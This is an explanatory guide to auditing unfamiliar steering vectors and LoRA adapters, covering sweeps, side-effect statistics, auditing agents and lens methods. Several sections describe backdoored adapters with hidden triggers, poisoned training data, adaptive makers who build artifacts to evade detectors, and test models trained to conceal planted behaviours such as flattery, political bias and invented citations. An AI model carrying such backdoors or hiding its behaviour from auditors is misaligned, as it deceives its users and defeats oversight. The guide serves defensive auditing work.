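# How to find out what an unfamiliar steering direction or adapter does before using it

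## Steering directions, adapters and what an auditor needs to know

Steering directions and adapters are small files that change how a language model behaves. A steering direction is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's activations, the values it computes while processing a text. An adapter is a compact change to the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one text to the next. People make these files for themselves and also publish them, and whoever downloads one usually gets a name, a short description and a block of numbers. Here, an *artifact* is either kind of file when it comes from someone else, and the *base model* is the trusted model it is applied to. Auditing an artifact means finding out what it does to the base model before using it.

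### The residual stream and steering directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that are now standard. Each token position has one running vector, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

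Since the layers work by addition, software can insert an addition of its own. At a chosen layer it replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering direction and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, make this addition at every token of the prompt and of the answer. They scale v to length 1 and then multiply it by a factor that makes strengths comparable between layers. Other makers keep the vector's raw length, so a strength of 4 in one file and a strength of 4 in another can be very different pushes. A vector that arrives without its layer and its intended range of strengths is only part of a steering direction.

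The usual recipe for v is *difference-in-means*. The maker collects texts that show a trait and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation on the texts with the trait and μ₋ is the mean on the texts without it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used harmful instructions as one set and harmless instructions as the other. The researchers computed a candidate vector at every layer for each of several token positions after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a variant that takes the activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

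The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, intended or not. If the texts that show the trait also happen to be longer or more formal, v will include length and formality too. The file's name describes the contrast the maker meant to draw.

Hobbyists often call these files *control vectors* and make them in other ways. The blog post *representation engineering*, for example, takes differences between pairs of contrasting prompts and extracts their main axis of variation to get one vector per layer. An auditor can treat these vectors the same way, because they are also added to the residual stream.

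### Adapters

A weight matrix W inside a layer turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it. If x has d_in numbers and the output has d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where the *rank* r is small. The change to the weights is their product, ΔW = BA, times a constant. With that constant written out, in the notation of the configuration file that comes with the adapter, the layer computes

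y = Wx + (lora_alpha / r) · B(Ax)

In this formula A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a change in the output. (Research papers write lora_alpha as α, but it has nothing to do with the steering strength.)

An adapter of rank r reduces the number of trained values for a matrix from d_in · d_out to r(d_in + d_out) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 stores 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Makers typically adapt several matrices in every layer, often the four projections in attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions in a transformer. With four matrices of this size in each of 32 layers, the adapter holds about 8.4 million numbers. A steering direction for one layer of a model of the same width holds 4,096.

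*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the factor lora_alpha / r keeps the size of the change roughly constant when the maker tries different ranks. Common settings make the factor 1 or 2. The factor is set in the configuration file, apart from the weights, so an auditor needs to check both. Doubling lora_alpha doubles ΔW even though the matrices stay the same. A variant called rsLoRA divides lora_alpha by the square root of r instead. With both r and lora_alpha at 64, the ordinary factor is 1 and the rsLoRA factor is 8, so changing this one setting changes the adapter's strength eightfold.

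Steering adds the same vector αv whatever the text is, although later layers may respond to it differently depending on the context. An adapter adds B(Ax), which varies with the layer's input x and can be close to zero on most inputs and large on a few, so an adapter can itself encode a rule that applies only to certain inputs.

### Why nobody can read the files by eye

Either file contains a long list of decimal numbers. In a steering direction, the individual numbers have no fixed meaning because the residual stream has no privileged basis, as *Circuits are all you need (or how to look inside transformers)* notes in its summary of Elhage and colleagues' work. No axis of the space is special, and a concept generally corresponds to a direction that runs across many coordinates. To interpret v, an auditor has to translate it into other terms, such as the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder,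 a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features.

Two adapters can also have identical effects even though their weights look unrelated. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, treat this ambiguity as the main obstacle to learning from adapter weights. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA unchanged. More generally, any invertible r by r matrix G gives a new pair, BG and G⁻¹A, with the same product. A comparison therefore has to start from ΔW, for instance by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size.

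The material that comes with a file is easier to read, but nothing ensures that it describes the file's effects accurately. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which documents the most common way to store adapters, lists three files: the weights, the configuration, and a README that serves as the model card. The software generates the card with a few entries filled in, and the adapter loads without error even if the card is missing or inaccurate. Han and colleagues observe that many shared adapters come with incomplete metadata and few training details.

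Security checks on the file don't show how an adapter changes a model's behaviour. The same documentation recommends the safetensors format over an older one built on Python's pickle utility, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Safetensors removes that danger, but the adapter's effect on the model still has to be tested separately. A file hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, can establish that a download matches what the maker published, but a harmful adapter can pass that check too.

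### How artifacts circulate

People share adapters mainly on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) count more than two million models on it. From its download records, they identified a new layer of intermediaries between the companies that train base models and the people who use them. These groups compress, fine-tune and repackage models or build adapters for them. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. That count includes all kinds of derivatives, not only adapters.

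Loading an adapter takes little effort. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the repository or folder it is loaded from needs to contain only the configuration file and the adapter's weights. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the adapter weights for a small model take up 6.3 megabytes.

Steering directions circulate on a smaller scale, mostly among people who run models on their own machines. Many of them use llama.cpp. Debian's manual page for the program lists start-up options for loading LoRA adapters and steering directions, which it calls control vectors. The program also includes a tool for making control vectors, *cvector-generator*. *Kimi K2.6 control vectors*, by gghfez, is a typical published set, made for a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It offers pairs such as optimism against nihilism and humility against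 narcissism, with the commands to load them, and had 454 downloads in a month. Each vector must run together with a second "debias" vector at a strength of exactly 1.0, so an audit of the nihilism file alone would test a setup that the maker never intended anyone to use.

### What an audit has to answer

An audit needs to determine whether the artifact has its labeled effect, what other effects it has, and under what conditions these effects occur. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

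A steering direction does not always do what its label describes. Ong and colleagues used difference-in-means to make directions for 67 behaviours, and counted a direction as valid only if it reliably shifted its own behaviour the right way. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, 52 of the 67 passed, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 47 did. Between a fifth and a third of the directions therefore failed, even though the researchers had used a standard method and had not meant to mislead anyone.

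A *side effect* is a change in a behaviour other than the intended one. When Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour and measured the others, they found statistically significant changes in 33 to 50% of the pairs they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each valid direction. Some matter little, but others affect safety. For example, steering a model towards harmless compliance can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Side effects can fall well outside a direction's label, as with the control vectors for Kimi K2.6, which gghfez presents as aids to creative writing but says can also change code, such as the colours the model picks for a user interface.

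Auditors ask about conditions because a test covers only the inputs and settings they try. An artifact may be harmful only at certain strengths, or may affect answers to medical questions but not small talk. Ong and colleagues ran every direction on six different sets of prompts because a change in behaviour is visible only on prompts that could elicit that behaviour.

The extreme case is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the rare token "cf" appears in the text. A trigger can also be a natural phrase, such as "Important update:". Ordinary testing would almost never include "cf" and might well miss the natural phrase, and the adapter would then seem normal.

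### Who made the file, and what the auditor has

How much an auditor can conclude from a clean result depends on the maker. An *honest but mistaken* maker believes a wrong label, as happened with the failed directions above. Direct tests of the labelled behaviour catch most such errors, and some makers run them. The maker of the Kimi K2.6 vectors held back two, empathy against sociopathy and compassion against sadism, because they had failed tests. But the model card does not describe those tests, so a downloader cannot tell what the released vectors passed.

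A maker who is *careless with data* trains on material that nobody has inspected and passes on whatever it contains, which can include someone else's backdoor. The label may be accurate, and the problem may be behaviour that the maker never thought to mention. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned 1, 3 or 5% of the training examples for their test adapters. At the 1% rate, a maker who checks twenty random examples has about an 82% chance of seeing no poisoned ones.

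A *hostile* maker wants the artifact to pass inspection. In the threat model of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the attacker publishes an adapter that is useful on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when the trigger is present, so popularity and good reviews don't show that it is safe. They assume the attacker has not designed the adapter to evade their detector. An *adaptive* maker, who knows the check and builds the artifact to pass it, is harder to catch, and a detector that works against the first kind of attacker may not catch this one.

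An auditor can seldom tell in advance which kind of maker is involved. The auditor normally has the artifact, full access to the base model's weights and activations, and perhaps a description, but not the training data or a list of possible triggers. Even the base model can be uncertain, because Hugging Face recommends naming it in an adapter's configuration but does not require it. The minimal configuration that Hugging Face describes lists only the type of adapter and the matrices it changes. An audit on the wrong base model or version tests a combination that nobody will use.

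When a method classifies artifacts as bad or clean, two numbers describe its accuracy. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad artifacts it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean ones it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. The chance that a flagged artifact is bad also depends on how common bad artifacts are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 adapters are bad, and a check has a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 9 of the bad adapters, missing one, and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so about five in six of the adapters it flags are clean.

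## Testing behaviour: sweeps, doses and auditing agents

The most direct way to audit an artifact is to run the base model with and without it on the same prompts and compare the answers. The auditor doesn't need to know what the numbers in the file mean. The difficulty is covering enough cases, which a *behavioural sweep* addresses by systematically testing many combinations of prompt, strength and behaviour. Ong and colleagues describe their sweep of 67 behaviours in enough detail for an auditor to copy it.

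### Running a sweep

The auditor first collects prompts. Ong and colleagues ran 96, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding tasks, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset customers, creative writing, and requests on the border of harmful. Each prompt had to give the model a chance to show a behaviour without naming that behaviour. To measure refusal, they wrote requests that a model might either refuse or answer, and never asked for a refusal. The borderline set includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a direction can make a model refuse too much as well as too little.

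The next step is to set the dose, because a strong enough push turns any answer into repetitive or garbled text, and scores on such text mean little. For each direction, the researchers looked for the widest range of strengths, negative to positive, at which every sampled answer stayed coherent. An answer passed if its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, rose by no more than 20%, and if at least 30% of its content was not repetition. The limits ran from ±0.008 to ±0.06 on the smaller Gemma model and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, so a strength that is safe on one model may not be safe on another. Even careful researchers can get the dose wrong. A later check showed that three directions on the smaller Gemma had run at 2.5 times their highest coherent strength. An auditor should also test the strength that the maker recommends, even if it produces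 incoherent text, because users will run that one.

Ong and colleagues then took five evenly spaced strengths within the range and sampled four answers per prompt at each, which makes 20 answers per prompt and 1,920 per direction. The full set of behaviours required about 128,000 answers per model. Based on the computing times they report, testing one direction on one model takes roughly three GPU-hours, including scoring.

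A second language model, the judge, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers did not use the single rating that the judge would have printed. They read the probability it assigned to each rating and took the average:

s = Σ r · p(r)

If a judge gives 70% probability to a rating of 2 and 30% to a rating of 3, the score is 2.3. Whole-number ratings would hide many small shifts.

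To turn the scores into an effect, the auditor fits a straight line for each prompt and each behaviour, with strength α on one axis and score s on the other. The slope is

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where the sums run over the prompt's 20 answers and ᾱ is the mean strength. Averaging β over the 96 prompts gives M, the direction's effect on that behaviour per unit of strength. Multiplying M by the width of the range gives the total change from one end to the other. With a range from −0.02 to 0.02 and a slope of 5 points per unit, the change is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. A straight line can understate an effect that sets in only near the top of the range. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, the line fitted poorly for 12 to 23% of prompts, against the 5% that chance would produce. The curvature was small, but it is a reason to look at the scores for each strength as well as the slope.

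Some slopes will differ from zero by luck. The researchers computed

t = M / (σ / √P)

where σ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts and P is the number of prompts. On each Gemma model they had 52 valid directions and 66 other behaviours, or 3,432 pairs. At the usual 5% level, about 170 of these pairs would look significant even if no direction had any side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 · k/m, where k is its place in the order, and accepts that result and all those before it. About 5% of the accepted results should then be false, at most. An auditor with a single direction still needs the correction, since 66 uncorrected tests produce about three false alarms.

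The last step is to steer with random directions as a control, which shows how much the scores move from disturbing the model at all. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the content of the steering directions. But the control covered only six combinations of direction and behaviour, with one random seed, so it would be better to run several random vectors through the whole sweep.

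An adapter normally has one intended strength, so the auditor can replace the slope with the difference between the adapted and base models' scores on the same prompt and keep the rest of the procedure.

### The matrix of side effects

The sweep produces a matrix with a row for each direction and a column for each behaviour. Between 33 and 50% of the direction-behaviour pairs showed a significant effect. The median change among these pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, about twice the smallest change the design could detect. Some changes were much larger, such as on the smaller Gemma, where a direction for giving clear explanations of policies raised the model's initiative by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours on that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

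One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. At one end the model elaborates, with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions, and at the other it gives short, punchy answers. An auditor can therefore expect many directions to make answers fuller or terser, whatever their label. Checking for that alone is not enough, because roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern. On the Gemma models, these included most of the effects on safety behaviours.

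Side effects between two behaviours also aren't symmetric. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. Steering the smaller Gemma towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This is one reason the angle between two directions poorly predicts their side effects.

The measurements are repeatable. Two halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a judge from another model family ranked the answers almost the same way as the first judge. The evidence from human ratings is much weaker. One of the researchers, without seeing the judge's scores, corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours. The corrected ratings agreed with the judge's scores to the preset standard on only four behaviours. An auditor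 who relies on a judge model should also read a sample of the answers.

### Safety side effects and the comparison with a prompt

Most of those 67 behaviours concern style and helpfulness. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured safety more broadly. They used five methods to make directions that suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in three small models, and then tested the steered models on 18 datasets. They compute two numbers. If y is a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1, then

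effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets )

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on the target closes half the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.5. If the score on one of four other datasets changes by 0.2 and the other three don't change, entanglement is √(0.04 / 4) = 0.1. Squaring the changes prevents a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another, but averaging still makes a single bad result look smaller, so an auditor needs the separate scores as well.

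Social behaviours suffered most, with scores for traits such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation falling by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal often damaged moral judgement, by up to 26%, and directions against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a standard reasoning benchmark would have revealed almost none of these effects. A direction's label was also a poor guide to its harmful side effects. For example, one intervention against hallucination made Llama-3.1-8B more biased, less moral and more willing to answer harmful requests.

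These results also depend on the settings. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. An auditor can run the same check with little compute at the recommended strength before starting a full sweep.

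A sweep shows a direction's side effects, and an ordinary prompt provides a baseline for judging whether they are acceptable. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and LoRA, on two Gemma 2 models with 15 metrics. When they weighted eleven side-effect metrics equally, no activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method without larger side effects overall. On the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the answers' relevance to the instruction by 0.11. Difference-in-means, at its best overall strength, raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. If a sentence in the system prompt has the same effect, there is little reason to accept the risks of an unfamiliar direction or adapter.

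The same experiments show that an auditor who tests only in English can measure the intended effect correctly but miss much of the damage. When Yang and colleagues moved from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the gain from difference-in-means stayed at 0.31, but the loss in relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. LoRA's gain also held, while its loss in relevance rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

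### Directions that work on some prompts and backfire on others

An average slope can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose a direction raises a score by 0.3 on 80 prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other 16. The mean effect is +0.2, which looks like a moderate success, although the score fell on one prompt in six.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this problem with 36 sets of two-choice questions and a Llama 2 model. Directions were more reliable when the differences between the paired training examples all pointed in much the same way. When the differences scattered, the average was a poor summary of the trait, and more prompts moved the wrong way. Reliability also rose with the separation between positive and negative examples along the direction, which Braun measures as

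d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two groups along the direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations.

An auditor rarely has the maker's training pairs, but can write new pairs for the labelled trait, project their activations onto the vector and compute d′. A low d′ is a warning that the direction may work unevenly, but computing it cannot replace testing, because Braun's results come from one model and multiple-choice answers. In the sweep, the auditor can report both the mean slope and the share of prompts whose slope has the wrong sign.

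Changing the text around a request can also make steering unreliable. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) includes tests that change this text but keep the target behaviour the same, without retuning the steering method. Even on unaltered prompts, some methods improved control of refusal on average but with noticeably more variation, so their average gains overstated their reliability.

### Auditing agents

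A fixed list of prompts is a weaker test for adapters because they can encode a rule that applies only to certain inputs. An *auditing agent* is a language model that chooses each new prompt based on the answers so far. It prompts the adapted model over many turns, forms and tests a hypothesis, and then reports a list of suspected behaviours or a risk score.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such agents. Each is Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA adapters added, so the models resemble what a downloader would run. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, invented citations on AI safety, and uncritical praise that only Anthropic researchers receive. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers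 also trained every model, with either a weaker or a stronger method, not to disclose its behaviour when asked.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write system prompts and hold conversations. After producing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as raw text, outside the chat format. Raw-text continuation without the helper gave no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The variety of prompts evidently mattered more than access to the technique. (With the same agent, an adapter that makes a model describe its own training reached 59%, as Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026),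 in *Introspection Adapters*, report, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison.)

An agent can discover a condition that it would not have guessed. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed that certain models praise Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. No tool helped much with the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success there averaged 22.2%, and the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

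These success rates may overstate how well the agent would do in practice, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, the agent knows there is something to find, and it has ten guesses. The rates also don't measure false alarms on clean adapters. Weak planted behaviours may instead lower the rates, because a behaviour that a model barely shows is hard to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models, with unmodified Qwen3-14B as the control. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than the control. Only seven passed. The rates above, however, come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model.

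Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, did measure false alarms. Their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models, 20 times each, and gave every audit a risk score from 0 to 10. They designed it for companies that sell fine-tuning, so it could read the training data as well as question the models before and after the change. Detection depended heavily on that access:

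| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools, including tests adapted to the data | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first two rows apply to someone who downloads an adapter without its training data. Many of the harmful models behaved normally until a prompt took a special form, such as a cipher or a trigger string, and the agent usually learned that form by reading the data. Repeating the audit helped when the data was available. A second-level agent that reviewed ten separate audits, each with access to the data and both models, detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

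The false positive rates come from only 100 audits, 20 on each of five benign fine-tunes, so a rate of 1% is a single false alarm. Other harmless adapters could produce many more. Some alarms also had a real basis. For example, a benign fine-tune on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Flagging that adapter is an error if a company is looking for attackers, but it is useful to someone who wants to know what the adapter does.

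### What it proves to find nothing

Suppose an artifact misbehaves on a share p of prompts, and the auditor draws n prompts independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 prompts with no failure, the bound is about 1%. An artifact that fails on one prompt in 200 would still pass this test 22% of the time.

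The formula assumes independent prompts, so repeated samples of the same prompt do not count as new ones. The 1,920 answers per direction in the sweep above come from 96 prompts. If none of them showed a failure, the bound on the share of prompts that cause trouble would be about 3%, not the 0.16% obtained by counting every answer. The formula also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the bound after 300 prompts rises from 1% to 1.25%. The bound covers one behaviour at a time. To be 95% confident about 67 behaviours together, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error between them, which raises the 300-prompt bound from 1% to about 2.4%.

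If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and always works, the auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor respond at least once. That is more than twenty times the number of answers that Ong and colleagues generated per model. If the backdoor responds to the trigger only half the time, the number of prompts doubles. These figures apply to prompts from real use. If the auditor writes the prompts, a trigger such as the token "cf" may never occur, however many prompts there are. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it into every prompt, so a bound on the average failure rate gives no protection against someone who chooses the inputs.

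The same reasoning applies to artifacts that behave well on the prompts their label suggests. Suppose an adapter for medical questions inserts a security flaw into 5% of the code it writes. Three hundred clean medical answers would support a bound of 1% for medical questions but wouldn't test the adapter's code. If the auditor instead spread the 300 prompts evenly over six kinds of task, including coding, the 50 coding prompts would have a 92% chance of exposing the flaw. The bound on each kind of task would be looser, about 6% instead of 1%. Spreading the prompts is usually worth it at first, because a side effect can appear in tasks far from those the label describes, and the auditor can add prompts later for the uses that matter most.

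The formula does not apply to an auditing agent, because the agent's prompts depend on earlier answers and are not a random sample. How much to trust an agent's clean report depends on the agent's measured detection rate. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 adapters are bad, and that the rates Egler and colleagues measured hold for them. With all tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent would miss between four and five of the bad adapters, and the chance that an unflagged adapter is bad would fall from 1% to about 0.45%. If the agent could only question the models, it would miss nearly all ten, and the chance would stay at about 1%.

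## Translating a direction into words

A sweep measures only the behaviours that the auditor thought to include. Reading the direction can suggest others to test, and it requires only the vector, its layer and the base model. A *lens* is a fixed formula that scores every token in the model's vocabulary against the vector, producing a ranked list of words. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about vectors in ordinary sentences.

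### The logit lens

A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual stream by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use this formula for a bare direction:

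s(v) = W_U · norm(√d · v / ‖v‖)

Here d is the number of entries in v, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and norm is the normalisation that the model applies before its output matrix. Stretching v to length √d makes it about as long as a typical activation. The auditor sorts the tokens by score and reads the top of the list. The bottom shows which tokens the direction makes less likely. With a negative steering strength, the top tokens become less likely and the bottom tokens more likely.

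The calculation takes one matrix multiplication, but it assumes that the remaining layers pass v on unchanged, which is roughly true only near the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that vectors earlier in the model have not yet rotated into the output's coordinates, so the direction that stands for a word at layer 10 may differ from the one at the end. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, is biased towards certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Such a failure can be hard to notice because the formula gives a ranked list for any vector, even a random one. A list of word fragments and punctuation is a clear warning, but a wrong list can also look sensible.

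### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure what the later layers do instead of ignoring them. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final residual stream:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final vector at position t′ changes per unit change in entry j of the layer-ℓ vector at position t. E stands for an average over prompts, positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards, so the lens also covers words that the model might produce later. Averaging is needed because derivatives from a single prompt partly reflect what that prompt is about. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining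 text.

To read a direction v, the auditor replaces v with J_ℓv in the logit-lens formula. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the two lenses are the same.

Fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. For a model with d = 4096, a thousand prompts require about 4.1 million backward passes, which software can run in batches. An auditor fits the lens only once per base model, and reading a direction afterward takes almost no compute. The *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face provides ready-made lenses for certain models, so auditors working with those models can skip the fitting.

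A toy model shows how the lenses can disagree. Suppose its residual stream has two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, and leave out the normalisation. Someone publishes the direction v = (2, 1) for an early layer. The measured Jacobian for that layer has the rows (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.5), so

J v = (0.2 × 2 + 0 × 1, 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = (0.4, 2.5)

Each token's score is its row of the output matrix multiplied by v for the logit lens, or by J v for the J-lens:

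| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.4 |
| polite | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2.9 |

This direction's main effect is to make "polite" more likely, because the later layers turn most of a push along the first axis into a push along the second. The logit lens skips those layers, so it makes the direction look as if it promotes rudeness.

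The J-lens can also mislead, because it averages over contexts. We would get the same matrix if the lower row were (3, 0.5) in half of all contexts and (−1, 0.5) in the rest. The direction would then raise the score of "polite" by 6.5 in some contexts and lower it by 1.5 in others, but the lens would show 2.5. A mean slope can hide prompts on which steering backfires in the same way. Derivatives also describe small changes, and adding a steering direction at its working strength may be a large change.

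*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) demonstrates two ways to read a direction with this lens. Both use each token's *J-lens vector*, which is its row of the product W_U J_ℓ. For "polite" in the example, this vector is (1, 0.5), and its inner product with v is again 2.5. The first way is to rank the tokens by inner product, which gives the usual list. The second is to approximate v as a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors. This sum is usually less repetitive than the ranked list, which can fill up with near-synonyms.

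### Refinements and limits of the lenses

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. A refined version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the *J++-lens*, estimates the matrix with less noise. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that it sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight results:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σ w_ℓ,i J_ℓ,i

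The weights w_ℓ,i come from tasks with a known intermediate step. For the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", for example, a good lens should show "heart" as the intermediate step. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The J++-lens also changes the backward pass so that errors build up less from layer to layer.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests that last change without the clusters. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The advantage grew with model size and was absent on the smallest models. The J-lens may not help on every model either, because *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that its benefits did not carry over to GPT-2, a small, older model. Both posts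 tested activations from real text, but Petrowitsch and colleagues got mixed results when they used the J-lens and J++-lens on differences between two models' activations. An auditor should therefore try a lens on a few directions with known effects before relying on it.

All of these lenses score single tokens, but many concepts have no token of their own. For example, a model may split "photoperiodism" into several pieces (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the J-lens to such concepts, but a behaviour like agreeing with the user's mistakes is even harder to recognise in a list of words.

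The lens may also miss most of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors much as people make steering directions. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length.

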